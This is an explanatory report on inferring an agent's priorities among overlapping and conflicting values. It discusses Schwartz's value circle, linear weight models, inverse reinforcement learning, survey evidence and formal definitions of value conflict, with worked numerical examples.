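# Inferring the values of an agent whose values overlap and conflict

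## Values, value systems and what it means to infer them

Value inference is the attempt to work out what an agent values, and how much it values each thing, from what it does and says. The agent can be a person or a computer program that makes choices. Psychologists have studied this with questionnaires since at least the 1960s, and economists with experiments in which people choose at different prices. Computer scientists took it up more recently because they want software that acts for people to respect their priorities. Value inference is also useful to policy-makers. For example, a council drafting subsidies for solar panels would like to know whether its citizens want panels to help the climate or to lower their electricity bills, because the answer is also relevant to its next energy policy.

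An agent with a single value would be fairly easy to interpret. But people hold many values at once, some of which overlap and some of which conflict, and most of what they do serves several values and works against others. Even two values can make inference difficult. For example, a woman driving to work may care both about getting there quickly and about burning little fuel. She can drive through the city centre or take the highway around it. An observer who sees her take the highway every morning could draw the obvious conclusion about which she cares about more and be wrong.

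### Values, groundings and weights

A value is an abstract aim, such as security or freedom, that guides what an agent prefers and does. Theorists have long disagreed about what kind of thing a value is. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions. One defines a value as a conception, another as a belief, and others as a principle or a conviction. Theorists agreed more about what values do, which is to guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable, and Osman and d'Inverno based their own model only on this function.

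The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values underlies much of this literature, adds two features that matter for inference. First, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) explains that values hold across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one particular thing. Second, people rank their values by importance, and the trade-off among all the values at stake guides how they act.

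An aim as abstract as sustainability implies nothing about a particular road without a grounding, a rule that gives how far each option serves a given value in a given setting. Groundings differ from place to place. In one mutual-aid community that Osman and d'Inverno describe, fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That rule would not suit a community whose volunteers look after older people, because the older members mostly ask for help and seldom offer it. There, fairness means dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. An observer who judged the second community by the first one's rule would wrongly conclude that its members care little about fairness.

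Once an observer has a grounding, they can describe the agent's priorities. A weight is a number for how much a value counts when the agent compares options. The simplest way to use weights is a linear model, which multiplies an option's score on each value by that value's weight and adds the results. A value system is the set of values an agent holds together with whatever determines their relative importance, and so the agent's preferences between options. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a value system as a weak order over the options, meaning a ranking that compares every pair of options and allows ties. This definition already assumes a lot about an agent whose values conflict.

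### The two routes in numbers

The driver example comes from the same paper, in which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call her two values efficiency and sustainability and ground them in travel time and fuel consumption. Less of either is better, so the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
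| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Route 1 is short but congested, so it is quick and heavy on fuel. Route 2 takes slightly longer and uses much less. Suppose that efficiency counts twice as much for her as sustainability. The linear model then gives:

- Route 1: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −3.6 − 2.0 = −5.6
- Route 2: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −4.2 − 1.2 = −5.4

She takes route 2, the highway, even though it is worse on efficiency, the value that matters more to her. It scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which counts double and so becomes a loss of 0.6, but it scores 0.8 higher on sustainability. An observer who inferred from her choice of the greener road that she puts sustainability first would get the order of her priorities wrong.

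The result depends on the linear model, in which a large gain on a minor value can make up for a small loss on a major one. A driver who settled every choice by her most important value, and considered the other only to break ties, would take route 1. Both drivers rank efficiency above sustainability but choose differently, so a ranking of values does not determine a ranking of options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that the linear assumption is strict and limits the value systems an agent can have. They also require non-negative weights, which rules out an agent who wants to act against some value.

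They also mention briefly that "twice as important" has no meaning apart from the units of the scores. If someone records the fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6. With weights 2 and 1, the totals are now −4.6 for route 1 and −4.8 for route 2, so the model ranks the city route first, even though nothing about her or the roads has changed. To recover her real preference, the observer has to raise the weight on sustainability to 2, which makes the two values look equally important. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't affect the choices, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same results as 2 and 1.

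### Identification, estimation and aggregation

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) separates three tasks that people tend to conflate. Identification is finding out which values are relevant to a decision. Estimation is finding out how an individual prioritises them. Aggregation is combining the priorities of many individuals into one value system for the group. To aggregate, the researcher must choose, for instance, between a value system that is closest to the majority's priorities and one that is not too far from those of the most dissatisfied person.

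Identifying an agent's values can be a substantial project in itself. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues had small groups of annotators read what citizens had written about a policy and list the values behind those opinions. For Dutch opinions on relaxing COVID-19 measures, the list included mental health and economic prosperity, which relate much more directly to the decision than a general value such as security. They argue for making a separate list for each context partly because people's priorities change with the context. For example, someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the two in a pandemic.

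From here on, this report is about estimation, such as working out one person's priorities when she has conflicting views about a bypass. Combining the views of two people who disagree about the bypass is aggregation. The tasks depend on one another, though Liscio and colleagues note that the influence of identification on estimation and aggregation is largely unexplored. That influence could matter because if the driver takes the highway out of fear of city traffic, and safety is missing from the observer's list of values, a linear model will attribute her choice to sustainability.

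Estimation also requires a grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the grounding from experts who compare options with respect to one value at a time, then learn each agent's weights from its choices. They assume that all the agents understand the values in roughly the same way. That seems reasonable for a value like patient autonomy in a hospital, where there is a professional consensus, but much less reasonable for fairness in the two communities above.

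### Kinds of evidence

The direct method is to ask people about their values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 specific values, such as social justice, by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives, and researchers combine the ratings into scores for the ten basic values. Critics say the answers are incomplete and hypothetical, and do not match what people do in real life.

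Asking for opinions on concrete issues has the same problem, and Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer basic priorities from single opinions of this kind. One popular set of four questions sorts people into materialists and post-materialists by the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating jobs, the number of people in each class changed substantially. The new item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the old one produced more in times of inflation. Most people who choose another goal on the list, protecting freedom of speech, are presumably tolerant, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might also choose it out of fear of the government.

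Choices are useful evidence because something is at stake in them, but one act bears on many values. In Schwartz's example, attending church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. An observer sees only that the person went, not which of these values influenced the choice.

Pairwise comparisons carry more information than plain choices. If someone always picks option A when B and C are also available, her choices don't show how she ranks B against C. An observer needs that ranking to predict what she will do when A is unavailable, and can get it by asking her to compare B with C.

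When an agent takes a sequence of actions, its decision is spread over many steps. The driver's trip becomes a series of turns, each taking its own amount of time and fuel, and the observer has to explain the whole path.

The remaining source is the reasons people write down for their choices. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, point out that someone may install solar panels for sustainability, for economic efficiency, for both or for neither, and that her own explanation may show which. They used a survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and 876 explained at least one of their choices in writing. Their method relies on Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly consists in treating it as a reason when deliberating.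 If that is right, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the reasons the person gives. This is less certain if people often choose first and find reasons afterwards, and Liscio and colleagues limit their claim to choices that people have deliberated about.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and a computer program learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts from an agent's behaviour, assumes it is the best the agent could do by its own standards, and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the first algorithms for doing this and identified the main obstacle, which is that a large set of rewards makes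 any given behaviour optimal. For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it fits anything the agent does and reveals nothing about the agent's values. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help, since, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress, the reward remains undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Researchers therefore add a criterion for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

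To estimate a value system in this way, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value its own reward and look for the weights that combine these rewards into the one the agent seems to be pursuing. Different weights can explain the same choice. The driver prefers route 2 whenever 0.8 times her weight on sustainability exceeds 0.3 times her weight on efficiency, so efficiency must count for less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Her actual ratio of 2 satisfies this, but so do a ratio of 1 and complete indifference to speed. These weights would lead to different choices between other roads. If the highway saved only half as much fuel, scoring −1.6 on sustainability, a driver with equal weights would still take it, but one who weighted efficiency twice as much as sustainability would go through the city.

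All of this assumes that the agent acts as well as it can on its values. But people make mistakes, and Liscio and colleagues cite a well-known criticism that an observer can't estimate both a person's rationality and her preferences from her behaviour without assuming something about how she decides.

### Values as separate items

The driver's two values are a list with a number beside each entry, and most computational work represents values in much the same way, whatever theory it cites. In *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) surveyed work on values in AI and found that most of it treated values as abstract entities with some preference ordering and examined them little further. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) still uses a similar representation. It cites Schwartz's arrangement of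 the basic values on a circle, where compatible values are adjacent and opposed values are across from each other, but it represents an agent's values as ten weights, updated from its observed actions. The weights alone don't record which values are adjacent.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) gives a simulated household agent seven fixed weights, which its designers derived from Schwartz's ten values. They dropped three values that had no clear application in a home with a single occupant, split security in two, and merged benevolence with conformity because, with nobody else there, both meant looking after the home. Merging two values that behaviour could not distinguish was sensible engineering. An observer of a real person living alone could not do the same, because that person may care about the two very differently and will show it as soon as guests arrive.

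There are exceptions. *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) presents a decision model in which values explicitly interact, so that what two values together contribute to an option's worth can differ from the sum of their separate contributions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) builds on Schwartz's point that a value's significance depends partly on its position among the others, and tests AI agents' values using pairs that the agents cannot both satisfy. Even in the route-choice work, correlations among the values in a road network modelled on Shanghai's made the drivers' value systems harder to learn.

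Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, state that an individual can simultaneously hold values that share an underlying motivation and values with opposing motivations. Different values can then lead to the same behaviour, and a single act can reflect several values, so an observer cannot safely attribute each act to one value. Tzeng and Dignum find no consensus on how to model these dependencies, especially where the values conflict or are hard to compare.

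## Shared and opposed motivations in Schwartz's theory

Schwartz's theory is the most widely used account of which values share a motivation and which have opposed ones. Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people can deal with each other smoothly only if they restrain impulses that would hurt others.

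Each of the ten basic values has its own goal. Most fall into one of four groups, which form two axes. Openness to change (new ideas and experiences) opposes conservation (order, self-restraint and keeping things as they are). Self-enhancement (one's own interests) opposes self-transcendence (the interests of others). The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top.

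| Basic value | Goal | Group | Narrower values since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | – |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement | – |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | – |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources |
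| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation | – |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

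The last column comes from *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), which divided six of the ten values and added two more, for a total of nineteen. The first addition is face, the wish to protect one's public image, which sits between power and security. The second is humility, the recognition of one's own insignificance, which sits between conservation and self-transcendence. Schwartz had always regarded the boundaries between values as arbitrary, since the motives blend into one another like the colours on a colour wheel, and researchers can divide them as finely as they need.

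Dividing values too coarsely can mislead an observer. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of Italy, Spain and Germany. In all three countries, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the opinion that immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict it at all. An observer who knew only that people with this opinion cared about security might well have supposed that they feared for their own safety.

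### Why neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict

Power and achievement are neighbours because both aim at social esteem. A surgeon pursues achievement if she wants recognition as the best in her hospital and power if she wants to run it, and success at either makes the other easier to attain.

Tradition and conformity are even closer. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that in both, people subordinate themselves to what society expects. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with regularly, such as parents and bosses, whose expectations may change. Tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs, whose demands are fixed. A son who gives up the family religion because his parents have given it up is conforming but not being traditional.

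Stimulation and tradition conflict because seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs. Achievement and benevolence conflict because pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping others. These are general tendencies, and whether two values conflict in a particular choice also depends on the options available.

Schwartz (2022) adds two further principles behind the order. The first is whether a value mainly concerns a person's own interests or their relations with other people. The second is whether it helps people cope with anxiety or motivates people who are relatively free of it. The second principle helps explain why power is next to security. Power is about personal interests and security is largely about social order, but people can pursue either as a defence against threats.

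According to Schwartz, people can pursue opposed values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. For example, an accountant may be cautious all week and go rock climbing on Sundays. The claim that opposed values require different acts is probably too strict for speech, as people often voice both sides of a conflict at once. For this reason, when Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, built Schwartz's circle of values into software that detects values in text, they penalised opposed pairs instead of forbidding them.

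The diagram also does not show exactly how much two values conflict. The spacing around the circle may be uneven, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that a value does not necessarily conflict most with the one directly across from it.

### From ratings to a map

Researchers derive the circle from questionnaires. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to do things in her own original way, and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale. The descriptions don't reveal that the study is about values. The version Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey has 21 descriptions.

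Some respondents rate nearly everything highly and others rate nearly everything low, so researchers usually correct for each person's average. An invented example with four people and only two values shows why:

| | Security | Stimulation | Own average | Security, corrected | Stimulation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Person B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
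| Person C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across people. The uncorrected ratings of security and stimulation have a correlation of 0.8, so the two values seem closely related, but this is only because A and B gave high ratings and C and D gave low ones. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings changes the correlation to −1. Schwartz defends this correction by arguing that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so a value's importance to someone should be measured relative to their other values.

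The next step is to correlate every pair of values. Schwartz reports corrected figures for Israeli students who completed both the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the older Schwartz Value Survey. Each pair has two correlations, because either value's score can come from either questionnaire.

| Pair | Position on the circle | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | Neighbours | 0.39 and 0.42 |
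| Tradition and conformity | Neighbours | 0.20 and 0.27 |
| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbours | 0.20 and −0.08 |
| Stimulation and tradition | Opposed | −0.24 and −0.16 |
| Achievement and benevolence | Opposed | −0.16 and −0.24 |
| Power and universalism | Opposed | −0.43 and −0.26 |

Most of these fit the theory, but benevolence and universalism are barely related in one of the two comparisons.

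Researchers test the theory with multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges items on a flat map so that the more strongly two items correlate, the closer together they are. They usually map the individual questions and then draw boundaries around those meant to measure the same value. If the theory is right, the regions form a circle in the predicted order. Schwartz reports broad support for the theory from such maps in 210 samples from 67 countries, with more than 64,000 respondents. The fit varied, however. With the Portrait Values Questionnaire, for instance, a few values were hard to tell apart among Black South Africans and among 12-year-old girls in Uganda.

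### Tests of the structure

Researchers use judgement to draw boundaries on a map, and those who know where the regions should be may find them too easily. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, carried out the first statistical test of the structure. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which questions measure which value and then calculate how well the observed correlations match that prediction. The results from two sets of 23 samples each supported both the ten separate values and the circular pattern of compatibility and conflict.

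Later tests gave less support to the divisions between neighbouring values. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz acknowledge in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that the first analyses of the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey showed the ten values were poorly distinguished from each other. An observer with someone's answers to that questionnaire might know that the person is committed to conservation but not whether the commitment comes from tradition or conformity.

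The nineteen-value version was partly an attempt to fix this. Schwartz and colleagues tested it on 6,059 people in ten countries, taking 0.90 as acceptable on one common index of fit. Their original 57 questions scored 0.87 among people who answered on a six-point scale and 0.84 among those who used an eleven-point scale. Removing nine questions and reassigning another raised the scores to 0.92 and 0.89. This improvement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose which questions to remove after seeing the data. The maps mostly showed the predicted order, but benevolence and universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples, except that one part of universalism kept its predicted position in three of them. Both values belong to self-transcendence, so the swap doesn't change the two axes.

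The theory also predicts that if something else correlates with values, its correlations should rise and fall smoothly around the circle. There would be no reason to expect this if the ten values were unrelated. Age follows the predicted pattern in a sample of 5,867 Italians. Its correlation is about 0.25 with security, conformity and tradition, then falls to 0.14 for benevolence and 0.13 for universalism. It continues down through self-direction (−0.16) and stimulation (−0.29) to hedonism (−0.35), then climbs back through achievement (−0.24) and power (−0.07).

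### Correlations across people and conflict within a person

All this evidence compares people with each other, whereas the theory is about conflict within each person. A negative correlation between security and stimulation means that people who rate one highly tend to rate the other low. This could happen even if no one felt torn between them. For example, older Italians rate security higher and stimulation lower than younger ones, so a sample of mixed ages would show some negative correlation for that reason alone.

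Age alone probably doesn't fully explain the correlation between the two values. If age were their only link, the correlation would be about 0.24 × (−0.29), or −0.07. Among the Israeli students, who presumably differed much less in age, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.35. But upbringing, religion and schooling could link the values in the same way, and together they might explain much more.

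Correcting for each person's average creates a further problem. In the example with four people, the corrected correlation had to be −1, whatever the people were like, because there were only two values and each person's corrected scores add up to zero, so one score is always the negative of the other.

With more values the effect is weaker but does not vanish. Suppose there are *k* values whose corrected scores all have variance *v*, and let *c* be the average covariance between two of them. Since each person's scores add up to zero, the variance of the sum is also zero:

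*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c* = 0, so *c* = −*v*/(*k* − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −1/(*k* − 1). For ten values this is −1/9, or about −0.11, even if no two values conflict.

The Israeli figures show the same effect. They compare two questionnaires, so each value also has a correlation with itself, and these correlations average 0.57. The correction forces a value's correlations with all ten values on the other questionnaire to sum to roughly zero, so the remaining nine should average −0.57/9, or −0.06. The 90 correlations between different values do average −0.06, so the correction is enough to explain why the typical correlation in the table is slightly negative.

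Correcting for general rating habits does not explain why power correlates at about 0.4 with achievement and negatively with universalism. The map depends mainly on such differences between correlations, because lowering every correlation by the same amount would leave the order of the pairs unchanged. The 2012 study provides better evidence, as Schwartz and colleagues made their maps from uncorrected ratings and still found most of the predicted order. They also estimated the correlations between the nineteen values in a model that accounted for general rating habits separately, and the average correlation was positive (0.18 for the six-point scale and 0.15 for the eleven-point scale). So the order around the circle seems to be real, but a modest negative correlation between two corrected scores is poor evidence of conflict.

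### Looking for the circle inside individuals

In *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used an unfolding model to address the objection about individuals. The model puts people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. It does not assume that the values form a circle, so the data could have produced another shape.

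If the values do form a circle, a person's position on the map constrains their whole set of priorities. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and someone is halfway between its centre and security. They are 0.5 from security, about 1.1 from the values a quarter of the way round, and 1.5 from the value directly opposite. Their ratings should therefore decline steadily from security to its opposite. Someone at the centre is equally far from every value and should rate them all about the same.

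Borg, Bardi and Schwartz analysed five samples, including a representative sample in Britain, a general sample in the United States and students in Britain and Iran. The values formed a clear circle in all five, largely in the predicted order, and the model represented most individuals well. Borg, Hertel and Hermann, in *Age and Personal Values*, reached a similar conclusion from two representative surveys. Older people were closer to conservation and further from openness to change, but the circle was largely the same at all ages.

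This is a stronger result than a circle of correlations. If individuals' priorities fit an unfolding model, the familiar pattern of correlations across people follows, but that pattern can also arise when individuals' priorities do not fit. Still, the data are people's ratings of importance, and a person may rate security highly and stimulation low because they find novelty dull, without feeling any conflict between the two. The model also allows for people near the centre, for whom opposed values are about equally important. Their choices would be the hardest to predict from the map.

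### Changing one value and watching the others

Experiments can test more directly whether values affect each other. In *Changing, priming, and acting on values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) changed how important people considered one set of values. Compatible values then became more important to them and opposed values less important, while values at right angles to the first set stayed the same. General agreeableness can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised all the ratings together.

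Their other experiments used priming, which means exposing people to words or ideas to see whether their behaviour changes. Priming security reduced people's tendency to think themselves better than average, and priming stimulation increased it. The opposite effects fit the theory, although it isn't obvious why thinking well of oneself should count as acting on stimulation.

A review by the Common Cause Foundation, a British organisation that works on values and social change, summarises another experiment with a clearer measure. In it, 112 psychology undergraduates memorised words and then looked for hidden words in a puzzle. One group's words included achievement values such as "ambitious" and "capable", a second group was primed with benevolence, and a control group memorised merely positive adjectives such as "happy" and "excellent". The achievement group found significantly more hidden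 words than the other two groups, and the benevolence group found significantly fewer than the control group.

The benevolence result is the more informative one, because we would expect thinking about ambition to make people try harder. Doing well in a word search takes nothing away from anyone else, so the students could succeed without being less kind. If their performance still dropped, activating one motive seems to have weakened the opposed one even though the two did not conflict in that situation.

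These results call for caution because the 112 students were split into three groups, with only about 37 in each if the groups were equal, and several famous priming results failed to replicate after this paper appeared. A later meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (2023), gives some support to a motivational explanation. It found that people's goals influence the effects of behaviour-related primes, such as the word "achieve", more than the effects of primes such as money. This fits Maio and colleagues' interpretation, though it is not a replication of their experiments.

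### Independent dimensions instead of a circle

On Schwartz's circle, conservation is opposite openness to change, so someone who gives one high priority should tend to give the other low priority. The German sociologist Helmut Klages instead treated roughly the same values as two separate dimensions. One covers duty and acceptance, such as discipline and obedience, and the other covers self-development, such as independence and creativity. In his view, a person can be high on both, high on one or low on both. He called being high on both a value synthesis.

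The two accounts lead to different inferences when an observer learns that a woman is strict about following rules. On Schwartz's theory, the observer should lower their estimate of how much she cares about independence. On Klages's, the observer has learned nothing about how much she cares about independence and needs separate evidence.

Borg, Hermann and colleagues compared the two accounts in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's ...*, using the Portrait Values Questionnaire and a questionnaire from sociology. Some of their findings fit the circle well. They concluded that the sociological questionnaire could supplement it, possibly by adding peace of mind as a value. Religion also fitted into the structure, although part of it was distinct from the other values.

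The disagreement is partly about what it means to value something highly. Someone who rates duty and independence at 6 and everything else at 3 still scores high on both after the correction, which is a problem for Schwartz's theory. But someone who rates all ten values at 6 gets the same corrected scores, and so the same priorities, as someone who rates them all at 2. Klages could say that the one who gives 6s is committed to both duty and independence and the one who gives 2s is committed to neither. This difference may not matter for predicting which of two options each will choose, but it could matter a great deal for predicting how much either would give up for any value.

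## Opposed values, situational conflict and correlated options

Schwartz's circle describes the goals behind values, and it leaves open how two values will relate in a particular choice. Novelty and tradition have opposed motivations, but someone who likes both can go to her great-grandparents' village for a festival she has never seen. Wanting to save money isn't opposed to wanting a short walk to the sights, yet a traveller may have to give up one for the other because central hotels cost more. It is easy to run four different relations together:

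| Relation | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed or shared motivation | The goals of the two values | Novelty tends to undermine tradition |
| Situational conflict or agreement | One action in one situation | Visiting the festival serves both |
| Correlation among options | The set of options on offer | Central hotels cost more |
| Derivation | The agent's beliefs about what leads to what | Valuing vaccination for the sake of health |

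Confusing opposed values, situational conflict and correlated options leads to bad predictions. An observer who sees a traveller give up convenience in an expensive city, and concludes that she doesn't care about it, will be surprised when she books a central hotel in a cheaper one.

### Conflict and agreement in one situation

Chhogyal and colleagues define conflict in terms of value states, which are numbers for how well each value is satisfied at a given moment. An action can raise a value's state, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two values are conflicting for a given action in a given situation if the action raises the state of one and lowers the state of the other. They are conforming if the action raises both states or lowers both.

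Their example is a buyer who values frugality and quality. A sturdy wooden table costs $200 and a flimsy plastic one costs $100. Buying the plastic table raises frugality but lowers quality, so the two values conflict. If the shop then halves the price of the wooden table, buying that one raises both, so the values conform, even though the buyer cares about the same things as before.

In the second half of this example, both tables now cost $100, so choosing the wooden one saves nothing compared with choosing the plastic one. It is frugal only compared with paying the old price, and not compared with buying no table. Applying the definitions therefore requires choosing a baseline, and that choice can turn a conflict into an agreement. The natural baseline for predicting a purchase is the best alternative on offer. By that standard, the wooden table is better on quality and equal on frugality,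 so the two values neither conflict nor conform.

### Values that conflict in every situation

Two values are inherently conflicting if every action, in every situation, either raises one and lowers the other or leaves both unchanged. They are inherently conforming if every action, in every situation, raises both, lowers both or leaves both unchanged. Chhogyal and colleagues illustrate this with four values, *a* to *d*, in a world with two actions and two situations. Values missing from a cell don't change.

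| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | *a* rises; *b*, *c* and *d* fall | *b* and *d* rise; *a* and *c* fall |
| Action 2 | *d* rises; *c* falls | *d* falls |

Here *a* and *b* inherently conflict, but *a* and *d* do not, because action 2 changes *d* without changing *a*. An observer who had seen only action 1 would conclude that *a* and *d* inherently conflict too, because that action moves them in opposite directions in both situations. To establish an inherent conflict by observation alone, an observer would have to see every action in every situation.

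Chhogyal and colleagues then prove that two values which both inherently conflict with a third must inherently conform with each other. Suppose that *v′* and *v″* both inherently conflict with *v* but do not inherently conform. They argue that some action in some situation must then raise one and lower the other. But *v′* and *v″* must both fall whenever *v* rises and both rise whenever *v* falls, so no action can move them in opposite directions, and the supposition is false.

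The proof skips a case, because *v′* and *v″* would also fail to conform if an action moved one and left the other alone. The conclusion still holds, and a direct proof is to list everything that an action can do to *v*:

| *v* | *v′* | *v″* |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In every row *v′* and *v″* do the same thing, which is what inherent conformity means.

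They then propose treating any two inherently conforming values as a single value, though they admit this could be contentious. Their reason is that the two have the same relations to every other value, so keeping both adds little. If we accept this, each value has at most one inherent opposite.

But the definitions record only the direction in which a value state moves, not the amount. Suppose a woman's only options for the afternoon are a swim and a hike. The swim adds 3 to her health and 1 to her enjoyment, and the hike adds 1 to her health and 3 to her enjoyment. Each option raises both values, so they inherently conform and the proposal would merge them. Yet she would swim if she cared only about health and hike if she cared only about enjoyment. An observer who had merged the two values could not explain her choice.

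Whether two values are merged also depends on which actions and situations are on the list, as with the household agent's combined value of benevolence and conformity. Schwartz separates tradition from conformity because of empirical findings, even though they share a goal. The merging proposal would also keep them separate, since the son who gives up the family religion to please his parents serves conformity but sets back tradition. Two values can therefore share a motivation and still fall well short of inherent conformity.

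### Whether any real pair is strictly opposed

Chhogyal and colleagues give two examples of inherently conflicting values. One is a free market economy and a regulated economy, since a legislator who supports a tariff promotes a regulated economy at the expense of a free market. The other is the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion.

Neither pair clearly meets the definition. A law that breaks up a monopoly adds regulation, but many supporters of free markets would say it makes the market freer. Better financial support for new parents could lead to fewer abortions without restricting anyone's choice, so people on both sides might welcome it. One could exclude such cases by definition, for instance by defining a free market as one without any regulation, but then the two values would be opposite ends of a single scale.

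They come close to this problem when they ask why not every value has an inherent opposite. The opposite of a healthy lifestyle would be an unhealthy lifestyle, which they dismiss as an artificial value that nobody would hold. On their view, strict pairs are those that already occur naturally in society. There are probably very few of these, because if two values differ in content at all, some action is likely to affect one without affecting the other, and one such action is enough for the pair to fail the definition.

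The opposed values on Schwartz's circle certainly don't meet it. A surgeon who succeeds at a difficult operation serves both achievement and benevolence.

Chhogyal and colleagues call a set of values inconsistent if it contains an inherently conflicting pair. Schwartz holds that everyone has many values, which vary in importance, and that people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation. The two accounts do not formally contradict each other, because Schwartz's opposed values aren't strict opposites. A person could hold all ten of his basic values and still have a consistent set under the first definition.

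Even for strict opposites, though, "inconsistent" seems to be the wrong word. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, but a person can coherently want two things that she can't have together. In the tariff example, the legislator values a free market *over* a regulated economy, and she could hold that priority while caring about both. If every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, she would always side with the free market. Her concern for regulation would never show in her votes, but it could still show in her regret or in what she says.

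### Acts that serve or hinder both sides

In some models, an agent never pursues conflicting values in a single action, so each action has a consistent set of values behind it. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) take this assumption from Schwartz in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, where they use the values two software agents share to calculate how far one should trust the other.

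One measure of A's trust in B is the number of values they share minus the number of A's values that B's values oppose. In the original example, A holds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, while B holds *a*, *b*, *e*, *f* and *g*, and *c* is opposed to both *e* and *f*. A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1, but B's trust in A is 2 − 2 = 0, because two of B's values oppose a single value of A's. If *e* and *f* were strict opposites of *c*, the merging proposal would make them one value and the trust would be 1 in both directions. So the way a modeller divides up opposed values can change the result even when the agents stay the same.

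They also mention a driver who runs a red light to get someone to hospital, which serves helpfulness but conflicts with respect for the law. Their model excludes such cases by assuming that an action satisfies every value relevant to it, which they call a strong assumption. They also note that two values may conflict in one context and not in another, but they don't pursue the point. An observer using this model could explain the driver's action only by helpfulness, and might conclude that she didn't care about the law, even if she had always stopped at red lights before.

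The driver pursues one value at the expense of the other, so she is not a counterexample to Schwartz's theory. The surgeon and the festival visitor are harder to reconcile with it, because each promotes two opposed values with one act.

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) discusses behaviours that other researchers call value-ambivalent, which some people perform for values on one side of the circle and others for values on the opposite side. For instance, one recruit might join the army for adventure and another to keep the country safe. Such a behaviour may not correlate with either value across people, because the two motives cancel out. An observer who relied on correlations could wrongly conclude that values did not influence the behaviour.

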